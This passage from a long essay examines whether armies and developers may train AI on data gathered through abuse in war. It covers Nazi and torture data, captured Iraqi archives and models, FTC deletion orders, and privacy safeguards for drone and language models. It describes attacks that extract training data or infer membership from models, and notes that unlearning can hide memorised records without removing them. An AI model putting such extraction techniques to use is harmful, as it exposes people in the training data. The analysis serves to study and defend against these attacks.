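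Pozos, in *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, replies that Rascher worked with properly trained scientists and that critics should not judge a 1942 report by later standards. Later, ethically conducted studies supported two of the findings, that alcohol does not change the rate of cooling and that another person's body heat is a poor way to rewarm someone. The non-fatal cooling data also fell within the range recorded for American pilots rescued from cold water.

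These confirmations all come from the range that other scientists could study without killing anyone. The only reason to want the Dachau data was the lethal range, where nobody can check the results and Rascher's own figures conflict. Berger therefore has the better argument on reliability. But his finding doesn't settle the ethical question because, as Gillam points out, data are unusable when the design is poor, not when the scientist has a bad character. Pozos thought much of the data accurate but came to oppose using it because he believed that doing so reinforces the idea that some human lives are worth less than others.

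### Which arguments apply to training

Berger's kind of objection applies strongly to statements made under torture. A prisoner in pain says whatever he thinks will make it stop, so a model trained on his answers learns what the interrogators already suspected. The model will still score well if the test data comes from the same interrogations. The objection is much weaker against other unlawfully obtained data. An illegal wiretap may record people speaking more frankly than they would in a lawful interview, and stealing a photograph doesn't make it less accurate.

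Developers can also test a finished model on data obtained lawfully and without force. In this respect, some conflict data is closer to another Nazi-era case, an anatomical atlas whose artists drew people executed by the Nazis. Any anatomist can check those drawings against another body. *AMA Code of Medical Ethics’ Opinions Related to the Legacies* (Schweikart and Chaet, 2021) describes a surgeon who used the atlas to help relieve a patient's nerve pain.

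According to the argument from complicity, people who use the results of wrongful research share in the wrong. Farahani and Janhonen (2024) argue in *Indignity of Nazi data* that a patient who benefits from Nazi research has not actively cooperated with the Nazis, but a researcher who knowingly picks the dataset has freely chosen to build on the crime. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows where a speech recogniser's training recordings came from is more implicated than a nurse who later uses the recogniser.

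Doctors usually try to reduce complicity by being open about the source. Under the American Medical Association's code, as Schweikart and Chaet describe it, such data should "virtually never" be published. The code allows an exception when rigorous analysis has validated the data, no other data exists and people would certainly die without it. The author must then disclose the data's origin, describe the wrong, give compelling reasons for using it and pay respect to the victims.

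Training makes it much harder to be open about the source of data, because a model's output does not cite its training data. Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, worries that tainted information silently becomes part of medical knowledge, and something very similar happens when a model is trained on such information. A developer can still disclose the source in the model's documentation and require every buyer to pass the notice on, though few users will read it.

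The argument that using data encourages further abuse is weak against citing Dachau, since the regime is gone and the SS killed Rascher in 1945. Farahani and Janhonen can only say that using the data might teach future scientists that they can bargain with evil. The argument is much stronger for conflict data, because the people who collected it may still be at work. A speech recogniser needs new recordings as dialects and code words change, so its developer comes to rely on the detention centre for a regular supply. In *When Research Serves Good Purposes*, Kirkwood (2021) considers the medical association's conditions too weak and also asks who collected the data. For training, that may be the most important question. An army doesn't reward torturers by using files it captured from an enemy's torture centre, but it does if it accepts such files from an ally that runs one.

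Article 15 of the UN Convention against Torture bars the use of statements made under torture as evidence in any proceedings, except against a person accused of the torture, but it does not mention other uses, such as training AI systems. In 2005 Britain's highest court excluded such statements from trials, though several of its judges accepted that the government could act on one to prevent an imminent attack. Training an AI system is hardly ever that urgent. Caplan holds that neither war nor national security justifies any use of information from torture.

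Respect for victims is a stronger consideration in current wars because many of the victims are alive and can be consulted. Farahani and Janhonen discuss Quinn's view that the Nazi experiments took away people's control over their lives, so victims or their families should control the data. Caplan recalls that survivors' opinions carried weight at a 1989 conference, but that people seldom cited those opinions after the survivors died. Survivors may also disagree. Pozos reports that a small number of Dachau survivors thought using the data was permissible, while relatives were angry. If a developer can separate the records, the simplest answer is to leave out those of anyone who objects.

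Hayward's argument from need rarely applies to training, because researchers can film trucks and pay people to record their voices, whereas they can't ethically freeze people to death. In the late 1980s, scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency drafted a study of phosgene, a poison gas used in industry, that drew on Nazi experiments on 52 French prisoners, four of whom died. Twenty-two of the agency's scientists protested, and its head, Lee Thomas, rejected the data because animal experiments and the medical records of workers exposed by accident could provide similar information. Cohen thinks rejecting the data was unprofessional with lives at stake, and the decision was at least debatable because few people have inhaled phosgene in measured doses. For most training data, looking for another source first is plainly right.

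### Archives taken out of Iraq

Captured archives raise a different problem because the people who remove them often say they are rescuing them. After the fall of Baghdad in 2003, the Iraq Memory Foundation, a private group led by the exile Kanan Makiya, took about 3 million pages from the headquarters of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath Party. It shipped them to the United States and in 2008 deposited them with the Hoover Institution at Stanford University.

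The Society of American Archivists and its Canadian counterpart warned in their *ACA/SAA Joint Statement on Iraqi Records* (2008) that the removal of the Iraqi records might be an act of pillage under the laws of war. *Iraqi files in US plunder or rescue* (2008) explains that an occupying power may take documents it needs for the war or the occupation, and reports the view of the society's president, Mark Greene, that a private group may not. Hoover's Richard Sousa said in Stanford Magazine's *Grim Treasure* that "we view this as protecting them for the Iraqi people".

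It was also unclear who could give permission on Iraq's behalf. The Hoover Institution says that the Iraqi government supported the foundation's request. But Iraq's acting culture minister declared his government's "absolute rejection" of the deal, according to Dawn. The national archivist also denied, in *Saad Eskander's open letter to the Hoover Institution* (2008), that an official who had commented on the matter represented the culture ministry. A developer who holds a letter from one official may therefore not have the state's consent.

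The original Baʿthist state records went back to Iraq in August 2020. Montgomery and Brill call the return clandestine in *The Captured Baʿthist State Records from the 2003 Iraq War*. The Hoover Institution later gave Iraq's ambassador a copy of the digital records, which contain nearly six million files. Hoover still had the contents after the papers were returned, and a developer needs only the files to train a model. Any agreement to return an archive should therefore also specify who may train on the copies.

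In 2018 *The New York Times* published "The ISIS Files", based on more than 15,000 pages that its reporter Rukmini Callimachi had collected in Iraq from buildings abandoned by the Islamic State. The newspaper said the Iraqi troops she accompanied had let her take them. Critics, including the Middle East Studies Association, questioned whether soldiers could give away such documents and warned that publication might endanger the people named in them. The newspaper and George Washington University digitised the pages, and the originals went to Iraq's embassy in Washington.

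The two cases share the problem of authority, but the danger to individuals was more immediate in the second. A tax receipt shows that a farmer paid the Islamic State, and a neighbour or a court could mistake that payment for support. In both cases, fire or looters might have destroyed the papers. That risk justifies copying and storing them, but not training a commercial language model on them, because training doesn't make the archive any safer.

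### Captured equipment and captured models

Under the law of war booty, a state owns the enemy state's military equipment that its forces capture. Article 53 of the 1907 Hague Regulations also lets an occupying army seize movable state property that could serve military operations. The army may also seize privately owned weapons and communications equipment, but must return them and settle compensation when peace comes. Prisoners keep their personal belongings under Article 18 of the Third Geneva Convention, except for items such as weapons, military equipment and military documents. An army may argue that a phone used to direct artillery is military equipment, but the family photographs on it are not, so the law of booty does not support using them to train a face recogniser.

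Samuel White, a military law researcher at UNSW Canberra, asks how these rules apply to AI in the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026). An army may dismantle a captured radar to learn how it works, and he sees little reason to bar it from extracting the model from a captured drone. But an army can retrain a model on new data and put it into quite different weapons, whereas a repaired tank is still recognisably the same tank. White concludes that capture now transfers "military knowledge" as well as equipment. A captured drone may hold only part of a system that runs in the cloud, and a captured server may hold many models but no weapons. He thinks the existing rules are broad enough to cover this, and that a new understanding of capture is needed more than new provisions.

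White is probably right about who owns the model, but ownership is a question between states. Unlike a captured tank, a captured model may have memorised the voices of prisoners or the faces of people at checkpoints. The enemy may have collected this data by force, and capturing the model doesn't give the new owner a better claim to it. The model has also learned the enemy's labels, so if the enemy's annotators marked ambulances as targets, the model will classify ambulances as targets. White asks whether a substantially retrained model needs a new weapons review under Article 36. It should get one, and the reviewers should treat the enemy's labels as unreliable until they have tested them.

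### Orders to delete a model

When a developer has already trained on improperly obtained data, a regulator may be able to order it to delete the model. The best-known order came from the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in a settlement with the photo storage company Everalbum announced in January 2021. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, when most of them could not turn it off. The company also combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses without giving them the photographs.

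The order required Everalbum to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces made without consent, and the models. JOLT Digest notes that it covered models developed "in any part" with the biometric data, so models trained partly on lawful images also had to be deleted. The World Privacy Forum reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", whereas the agency had let earlier violators keep their algorithms. The FTC made the order final that May. It has since imposed similar terms on WW International over children's data in a weight-loss app (2022), and on the doorbell company Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid (both 2023). In Europe, the joint board of data protection authorities said in December 2024 that these authorities may order a company to erase a model it trained unlawfully.

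Deletion reduces the incentive to use unlawfully obtained data more than a fine does, because the developer loses what it gained. It doesn't help people the model has already harmed, and a customer may still have a copy. The FTC polices businesses, so it couldn't order the US Army to delete anything. A defence ministry can require deletion in its contracts, and require developers to log which batches went into which version of a model. It should also ask for a second version trained without any doubtful batch. Otherwise, if the data turns out to come from a torture centre, the ministry has to choose between keeping the model and leaving its troops without one during a war.

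### Refusal, restricted use, review and free use

A developer should refuse statements and labels obtained through torture, and anything supplied by an abusive unit that is still operating, even if it looks useful. It should also refuse a stolen aid register, and detainee data whose seller won't answer questions about custody. If data is unlawful because it came from secret surveillance of a whole population, as critics say of Israel's interception of Palestinian calls, a warrant issued afterwards doesn't fix the problem, because the people affected still can't object.

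Some data obtained through abuse can help the people who were abused. Investigators who obtain a torture centre's files could train a model to find phrases repeated across hundreds of confessions, which would be evidence that the interrogators dictated them. This fits the exception in Article 15 of the UN Convention against Torture, which lets a court hear such statements as evidence against an alleged torturer. Survivors' and families' organisations should be able to veto the project. The model should stay with the investigators and never go to an army or a company.

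Independent review suits disputed cases, such as captured models, archives with contested custody, and intercepts that an agency collected under a defective order. Farahani and Janhonen propose a board under UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, with ethicists, doctors and representatives of the victims. They would also require a minimum expected health benefit, which makes sense for medicine but not for a targeting model, whose benefits and harms fall on different people. A more useful test is to train the model with and without the disputed data. If the difference in performance is small, the reviewers can reject the data without settling the harder moral question. If it's large, they should ask what it would cost to collect a lawful substitute and who would profit from approval.

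The origin of data doesn't restrict its use in training if an army recorded it lawfully and kept a log, or if the army captured it from the enemy's armed forces and it identifies nobody. The usual examples are technical manuals, radar recordings and pictures of empty vehicles. Captured drone video needs more care, even when the drone is lawful booty, because the enemy's camera may have filmed identifiable civilians.

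## What technical safeguards protect and what they leave exposed

Even a dataset with a clean history, like the village clip, can expose the woman with the bicycle if someone leaks the footage or extracts information about her from a model trained on it. Engineers have tools against both risks. The CIGI paper lists encryption, masking and anonymisation among the standard practices for military AI data. Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but ordinary training requires decrypting them, so encryption does not limit what the model learns.

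### Collecting less and waiting longer

The simplest safeguard is to hand over less data, since the recipient can't leak what it never received. A truck detector may need forty of the clip's 1,200 frames, and the army can crop each one around the truck and leave out the flight log. But if tight cropping removes every cyclist beside a truck, the detector has no examples of what to ignore. The army can avoid most of this problem by keeping the woman's outline and dropping the seconds that show her house.

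Delaying the release of data mostly protects the army. After a few weeks its positions have changed and its tactics are probably out of date. A woman whose house appears in the data gains much less, because the house stays where it is. A soldier filmed surrendering gains almost nothing, because his commanders could punish him or his relatives years later. Delay also makes detectors less current, and a three-month hold on all data would rule out the one-week retraining that the acoustic network Zvook relies on. A single delay for a whole dataset is therefore a bad compromise. An army could instead release pictures of empty vehicles at once and hold identifiable footage of a surrender until the soldier is safe.

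### Blurring faces and removing locations

To anonymise the clip, a developer runs a face detector over every frame, blurs the faces it finds, and deletes the coordinates and time from the file. This stops anyone from feeding faces from a leaked dataset into a search service such as Clearview's. Blurring also has little effect on a model's accuracy. Yang and colleagues found in 2022 that blurring the faces in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by about one percentage point at most.

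Face detectors used for blurring miss some faces, particularly small ones seen from above, and even when a woman's face is blurred, people who know her can recognise her by her coat, her bicycle and the road. Deleting the coordinates leaves the landscape in the picture, and investigators routinely locate videos by matching rooftops and bends in the road with satellite images.

Re-identification usually works by linking a dataset to another source. In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov identified individual Netflix subscribers in an anonymised set of film ratings by comparing it with public reviews. For the clip, the other source could be a copy that the brigade posted on Telegram with the village's name in the caption. In *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues call simple anonymisation a fragile defence because nobody can predict every dataset that an attacker might link.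 Blurring is still worth doing, but the blurred clip probably remains personal data about the woman, so a developer can't rely on blurring to avoid the GDPR.

### Closed platforms

On a closed training platform, the developer sends code to the data owner, who keeps the footage on its own servers, runs the training there, and releases the finished model and its test scores, as Ukraine does for approved companies. The developer can't copy the collection, resell it or reuse it for an undeclared purpose, and the owner has a record of which batch went into which model. The loss in accuracy is hard to measure. Engineers find many labelling errors by looking at the examples their model gets wrong, which they can't do if the owner shows them nothing. The platform also gathers all the data in one place, which makes a single break-in worse.

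The main gap is the finished model, because every training example has changed its parameters. The platform has no step that separates information about trucks in general from information about one truck on one road, so both leave with the model. A dishonest developer could exploit this. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed in 2017 that malicious training code can hide copies of the training data inside a model that still performs well, so the data owner has to inspect the code as well as guard the servers.

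How a model is delivered also affects how much it exposes. Customers who can only send it pictures and receive boxes around detected objects see little of its inner workings. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), stronger attacks become possible once an attacker can observe a model's weights, its internal numbers. A drone that finds its own targets carries the weights on board, and if it comes down intact in enemy territory, the other side may well obtain them.

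### What researchers have recovered from models

A good language model can complete a sentence it has never seen, so a correct completion doesn't prove memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, count a passage as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than it would give comparable text from outside the training data. They tested OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 written later. They gave it the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50. It did so for 0.74 percent of the training passages and for one of the later ones, whose text turned out to have been in the training data after all. With ten-token continuations, it reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages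 and about 1.8 percent of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying was predictable text.

Models memorise some texts far more than others, which averages obscure. By one measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*, another novel in its training data. An attacker who already had the preceding words and made 100,000 attempts per passage could recover only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Some of the other memorised passages would take more attempts than any computer could make.

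*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training sequences, depending on the model and the test, and notes that duplicated sequences are more likely to be memorised. Drone video consists largely of near-duplicate frames. If duplication has the same effect in video as in text, cutting 1,200 frames to forty reduces memorisation as well as exposure to leaks.

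Image generators also reproduce their training data. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) studied models that build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. They supplied the beginning of a training image and let the model finish it. With 5,000 generated images, they recovered 698 training images from one model, but only 36 and 5 from two others. Earlier researchers had needed 175 million generated images to find 50 memorised training images in a diffusion model, the more common kind of image generator.

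A truck detector outputs only boxes and labels, so users cannot prompt it to reproduce the road in a training image. Extraction of training data is a much greater concern for a language model trained on interviewers' notes or an image or video generator trained on strike footage.

Detectors are more vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record works out whether a developer trained on it. Researchers often score these attacks by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training example above a random one the model wasn't trained on. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on language models. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models on different subsets of the same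 web text to compare how models respond to a passage when it is in their training data and when it isn't. Under normal training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7.

Robot-control models revealed far more about which data they were trained on. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They trained the models further on half of a set of recorded robot tasks, then tried to identify which recordings had been used. Using complete recordings and only the smoothness of one model's movements, they reached an AUC of about 0.999.

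The number of times a model is trained on each example probably explains much of the difference. Large language models are often trained in a single pass over their data. When Hayes and colleagues halved the dataset and trained on it twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Developers of robot models often make many passes over a small dataset, and a company adapting a general model to a few thousand drone flights would probably do the same. The robot result is therefore the better guide to a self-steering drone, even though the tasks were simulated.

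This matters only if membership reveals something, as it can in war. Suppose a resident photographs a column of vehicles and sends the picture to her army's chatbot. The enemy later occupies the town, finds the picture on her phone, and tests it against the model in a captured drone. A strong match suggests that she was an informant. The same technique can help victims, and Peng and colleagues suggest it for detecting unauthorised use of a dataset. A test with an AUC of 0.7 would provide poor evidence for either purpose.

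Military developers also want detectors that decoys and camouflage can't fool. The usual method is to train them on deliberately deceptive images, but *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the more robust this training makes a model, the more the model leaks about which images were in its training data.

A developer's assurance that known attacks failed is weak evidence of safety. The best existing attack that Kowalczuk and colleagues tried on the image models detected 16.68 percent of training images while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others, but their own tailored attack detected 94.57 percent at the same error rate. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports better results than earlier methods with less than 5 percent of the computation. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between extraction and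 membership inference, so passing an extraction test doesn't show resistance to membership inference.

### Federated training

Federated training avoids collecting records in one place. If five military hospitals use it, each trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the model's numbers to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and sends back an improved model, and the cycle repeats. A break-in at the coordinator then exposes no patient files, whereas the attackers who broke into a Red Cross contractor's systems in 2021 reached records from at least 60 national societies.

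The model changes that hospitals share can reveal the data used in training. In 2019, researchers reconstructed training images from such changes almost perfectly in small tests. Cryptographic methods can hide each hospital's contribution and reveal only the total, but if there are just two participants, each can subtract its own share to find the other's. The finished model can still memorise records, just as it could if the data had been pooled. Accuracy may suffer when the sites hold very different data, as a front-line hospital and a rehabilitation clinic do.

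Federated training also makes the provenance check harder. If an allied intelligence service trains on recordings from a detention centre and shares only model updates, the other partners can't see what data it used. They should require every participant to provide the batch records they would demand from a seller and to allow on-site inspection of the data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training, with a mathematical guarantee. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

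Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, including one record in the data makes no outcome more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the protection as strong for values below 1 and reasonable for values below 10.

Two changes to each training step provide this property. The software calculates how each record would shift the model's numbers and scales down any shift that exceeds a fixed size, so that no record can have a large effect. Then it adds enough random noise to hide whether any particular record was included.

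How much differential privacy protects a person depends on what counts as a record. If a developer trains on drone footage with each frame as one record and advertises ε = 0.1, the probability ratio for a person who appears in one frame is at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. The woman with the bicycle appears in 50 frames. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) describes a group-privacy theorem for datasets that differ in several entries. The limits multiply, and *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) gives the ratio for n entries as up to e^(nε). Her guarantee is therefore only ε = 50 × 0.1 = 5, where the ratio can reach about 148.

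The last column of the table is for an analyst who initially thinks it equally likely that her frames were or weren't in the data. It gives the highest certainty he could reach by studying the model, if δ is ignored.

| Frames she appears in | ε that covers her | Largest probability ratio | Analyst's greatest certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
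| 100 | 10 | about 22,000 | 99.995% |

So a value of ε that is usually considered reasonable could, in theory, let an attacker become nearly certain whether a person's record is in the data. These figures are upper limits that assume the attacker has every other record and unlimited computing power, and real attackers do much worse. An aid agency might accept ε = 5 for a harmless forecast, but it shouldn't promise people that this makes them untraceable.

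Retraining also weakens the privacy guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that under the basic rule, the ε values of successive computations on the same data add up, though finer accounting gives a somewhat lower total. If a developer retrains a detector every week for a year with the same frame in the data each time, an ε of 0.1 per run adds up to as much as 5.2.

One way to protect a person who appears in many frames is to treat all those frames as a single record. But the developer must then know which frames show that person, and tracking people across the collection would be a worse intrusion than training on it. Ponomareva and colleagues say that real datasets essentially never have perfect labels of this kind. Treating each flight as one record is more practical because it protects people without identifying them, although it protects them less if they are filmed on many flights.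 Crowds are harder still because each frame shows several people. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by selecting a subset of the examples in which each person appears only a limited number of times.

Grouping more data into each record also leaves fewer records, and the method needs many records to hide each one. For fine-tuning language models, Ponomareva and colleagues put the minimum in the tens of thousands. A Ukrainian system with footage from 15,000 drone crews could meet that minimum many times over if it counted each flight as a record, but a research group with 119 videos could not reach it.

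The loss of accuracy can be severe. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) is a language model with a billion parameters, trained from the start at ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its developers tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, but they found some in every earlier Gemma model they compared. VaultGemma scored 39 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 11 on general-knowledge questions, while an ordinary model of similar size scored 61 and 40. Its developers judge it roughly equal to ordinary models from five years earlier.

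Adding the noise only while adapting an existing model still lowers accuracy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79.5 to 46.2 percent at ε = 3, on a task where guessing gets about a third right. Relaxing ε to 8 recovered only two percentage points. Accuracy at sorting news articles by topic fell less, from 90.1 to 75.3 percent. Both tests used small language models, and the loss for a drone's detector could be quite different.

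Differential privacy also reduces accuracy unevenly, because it keeps the model from relying on a few examples. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in 2019 that it reduced accuracy most for groups that were already rare in the data. Footage of surrender is very rare compared with footage of trucks, so strong noise could remove the model's ability to recognize a surrendering soldier, who should be spared. If a model helps decide whom to attack, its developer should measure errors on surrendering soldiers and civilians before and after adding noise, and accept a weaker privacy guarantee if those errors rise. A truck detector doesn't need people's faces, so removing them from the footage would probably protect people more than adding noise and reduce accuracy less.

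Sellers may overstate the privacy protection they offer. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help buyers assess such claims. A buyer of a conflict model should ask what counts as one record, what ε and δ will be after all planned retraining, and which training the guarantee covers. If a company uses differential privacy only to adapt a model that was trained without it, the guarantee covers only the new data. The VaultGemma team warns that adapting a model this way doesn't erase anything it had already memorised. For a general model, that could include war videos from social media.

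Some developers propose training on artificial data instead. If a simulator produces the images without real footage, as in some munitions projects, no one in a real video is at risk. But a generator trained on real footage may copy it. *RELICT-NI*, which presents a method for finding such copies in artificial brain scans, classed 90 percent of the generated CT scans as replicas of training scans, but only 10 percent of the generated images of blood vessels. A developer can train the generator itself with differential privacy, and the guarantee then covers every image it produces and every model trained on those images.

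### Deleting the data and removing its traces

Deleting the dataset after training prevents later theft and reuse, but only if backups and partners' copies are deleted too. Deletion does not change the finished model, and it leaves the developer unable to retrain it or investigate an error, so an army may prefer to keep a small sealed test set.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. The reliable way is to retrain the model without them. Developers can reduce the computation this takes by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' outputs. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose data included the deleted example. Because each model learns from less data, accuracy falls somewhat.

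The cheaper unlearning methods adjust the finished model until it performs badly on the examples it should forget, but they often hide information without removing it. In 2024, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of them. The model recovered 88 percent of its original accuracy on the other facts, which it couldn't have done if they were gone. The same year, Zhang and colleagues found that models kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83 percent after a routine compression step that rounds the model's numbers. Newer methods may do better, but a company that offers unlearning should have to show that its method passes both tests. The compression test is particularly important for drones, because developers often compress a model to fit it on board.

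A model may still retain a record that it no longer reproduces. Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to extract a passage is no evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, because another prompt or method might succeed.

Retraining is better than unlearning for small models. The detector that Shuvo and colleagues built takes about an hour to train, so its developer should remove any withdrawn clip before training the next version. Retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so its developer should leave out from the start any record that it might later have to remove. Neither retraining nor unlearning changes the copies already installed on drones.

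### Harms that privacy tools don't address

All these tools protect people from being exposed by data about themselves. Privacy International writes that privacy-preserving technologies have not yet proved effective against the risks of autonomous weapons. This criticism is fair for weapons, because nobody has published a test like VaultGemma's for them, but it is too broad for the technology as a whole. VaultGemma's developers reduced the model's memorisation of text below what they could detect. The stronger objection to relying on these tools is that some of the worst harms don't involve exposure.

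Privacy safeguards don't stop an army from using the data to build a more accurate weapon. It could train a targeting model with perfect privacy, so that no one learns that the woman was on the road, and then use it to attack people in the next valley. The strength of the privacy guarantee has no bearing on whether those attacks are justified. More data doesn't guarantee more careful attacks, either. Privacy International argues that feeding more data to a system that recommends targets can lengthen the list without making it more precise. The organization relies on one press investigation of an Israeli system, but the mechanism is plausible, because a system that scores more people will produce more names unless someone also raises the threshold.

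Other harms fall on the group that the data describes. Differential privacy hides individuals but keeps the general patterns that models are trained to learn. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) cites an example from Cynthia Dwork, one of the method's inventors. Someone who knows that the American broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height from a published average, even though she is in no Lithuanian database. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) describes a similar attack that infers private facts about people whether they gave their data, withheld it or lied.

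A model trained on wartime data could learn a link between a home district, a dialect and having sons in a militia. If an army trains the model on a register of displaced families, it can apply that link at a checkpoint to a family that refused to register, even when every individual in the register is protected. Removing the family's data would not help, because the register never included it. The only technical remedy is to stop the model from learning the link, but if that link is what the army wants, it then has no reason to train the model.

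Strong privacy protection can even spread these harms. Ponomareva and colleagues count unlimited reuse of differentially private data, with no further loss of privacy, as an advantage. This helps with forecasting food needs, but with a targeting model it removes one of the owner's reasons to refuse the next buyer. The army should therefore decide who may receive the model before it considers how much noise to add.

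## What a trained model may be used for later

When an army passes on a model developed for war, it also passes on an ability that often has other uses. A dataset or model is dual-use if it can serve both military and civilian ends, or both harmful and beneficial ones. A detector that finds earthquake survivors in rubble and one that finds soldiers to strike both have to learn what a human body looks like from above, when it is a few pixels across and half hidden by debris. They differ mainly in the last stage of training and in what the software does after it finds someone.

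### The same pictures for rescue and for targeting

Developers usually build an object detector by taking one already trained on everyday photographs, adapting it to aerial images, and then adapting it again to the task if they have suitable images. VisDrone, a public collection of videos and 10,209 images taken by drones over Chinese cities and suburbs, can be used for the middle step whether the final task is civilian or military.

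In *GLIDE*, Farrell, Li and Christensen (2025) describe a search-and-rescue system in which two drones guide a driverless golf cart to casualties. They adapted YOLO11, a public detector, to the VisDrone dataset and then mapped its "people" label to "victims". In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) adapted YOLO11 and several other detectors to the same dataset, then tested them on people, tanks and other vehicles filmed at military sites in France and Norway. The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO and companies such as Rheinmetall and Kongsberg, wanted to know whether civilian data could make up for the scarcity of military data.

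Training on VisDrone helped only to a limited extent. The team scored each detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. On pictures taken from the air, the score of one version of RT-DETR, a public detector, rose from 17.5 to 27.1 after training on VisDrone. But every detector did badly on small objects seen from the air, and training on VisDrone lowered the scores on pictures taken from the ground. The team concluded that training on military images was still crucial.

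Public data is enough to build a mediocre aerial detector, but an army or archive that refuses to share its footage withholds what would make the detector good in a war. The same refusal can hurt rescuers, who need pictures of shelled buildings with people in them and can't get those from public datasets such as VisDrone.

### Labels, test conditions and weights

A developer's choice of labels can make some later uses harder. *DRespNeT* (2025), a dataset of drone footage filmed after earthquakes, has 28 labels, including blocked doors, accessible gaps, visible civilians and rescue teams. A model trained with these labels shows rescuers the way into a building. Someone who wanted a targeting model would have to replace the labels, but could keep most of what the model had learned about rubble and bodies. Relabeling would take a modest amount of work, since one person annotated the dataset's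 205 original frames at about an hour each, or roughly five weeks in total.

Leaving people out of the training data altogether is more effective. A developer quoted by CEPA explains that careful tagging lets companies train for very specific tasks. A company that wants to intercept Shahed attack drones, for example, needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds and none of trenches. A model trained only on those pictures has great defensive value but is a poor starting point for hunting people. The truck detector from the village road can't be trained this way, because it has to recognise the woman with the bicycle to hold back when she is near. The label "person" protects her if the drone's software aborts when the label appears, but a later owner could change that rule and use the same label to find her.

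Test conditions limit later use less strictly, by giving a buyer grounds to refuse an untested use. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three rescue detectors, trained on clear daylight pictures, on images altered to imitate smoke, rain, floodwater and poor light. In rain, the detectors lost at most 11 percent of their recall on one of the two datasets. When the light was cut to about a twentieth, which the researchers compare to a dim dusk, all three found nobody on either dataset. In 300 real drone photographs taken at night, 2 of the 759 people were found.

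The failure is also hard to notice, because a frame in which the detector misses everyone looks the same as an empty one. A rescue team may then move on from a field where someone is lying. An army that uses the detector to check for civilians before a strike may take a blank frame as permission to strike. Such mistakes are harder to excuse if the developer has published scores for each condition, and more likely if the developer has published only a good daylight score.

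Releasing a model's weights has the largest effect on what it can be used for later, and nobody can recall them after publication. Anyone who has the weights can replace the labels or retrain the model, which a customer who can only send images and receive bounding boxes can't do. For a small detector, this takes little more than a graphics card and some annotated images. The smallest YOLO11 has 2.6 million parameters, so it fits on a drone's computer and copies in seconds.

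### What happens away from the original front

Even an honest buyer can misuse a model by using it in a new place. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that vehicle detectors trained in one region often work poorly in others because roads, vehicles, light and camera angles differ. The paper's adaptation method improved scores by 4 to 23 percent, but it needs some data from the new place. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that people still have to modify and retrain drone models for new environments.

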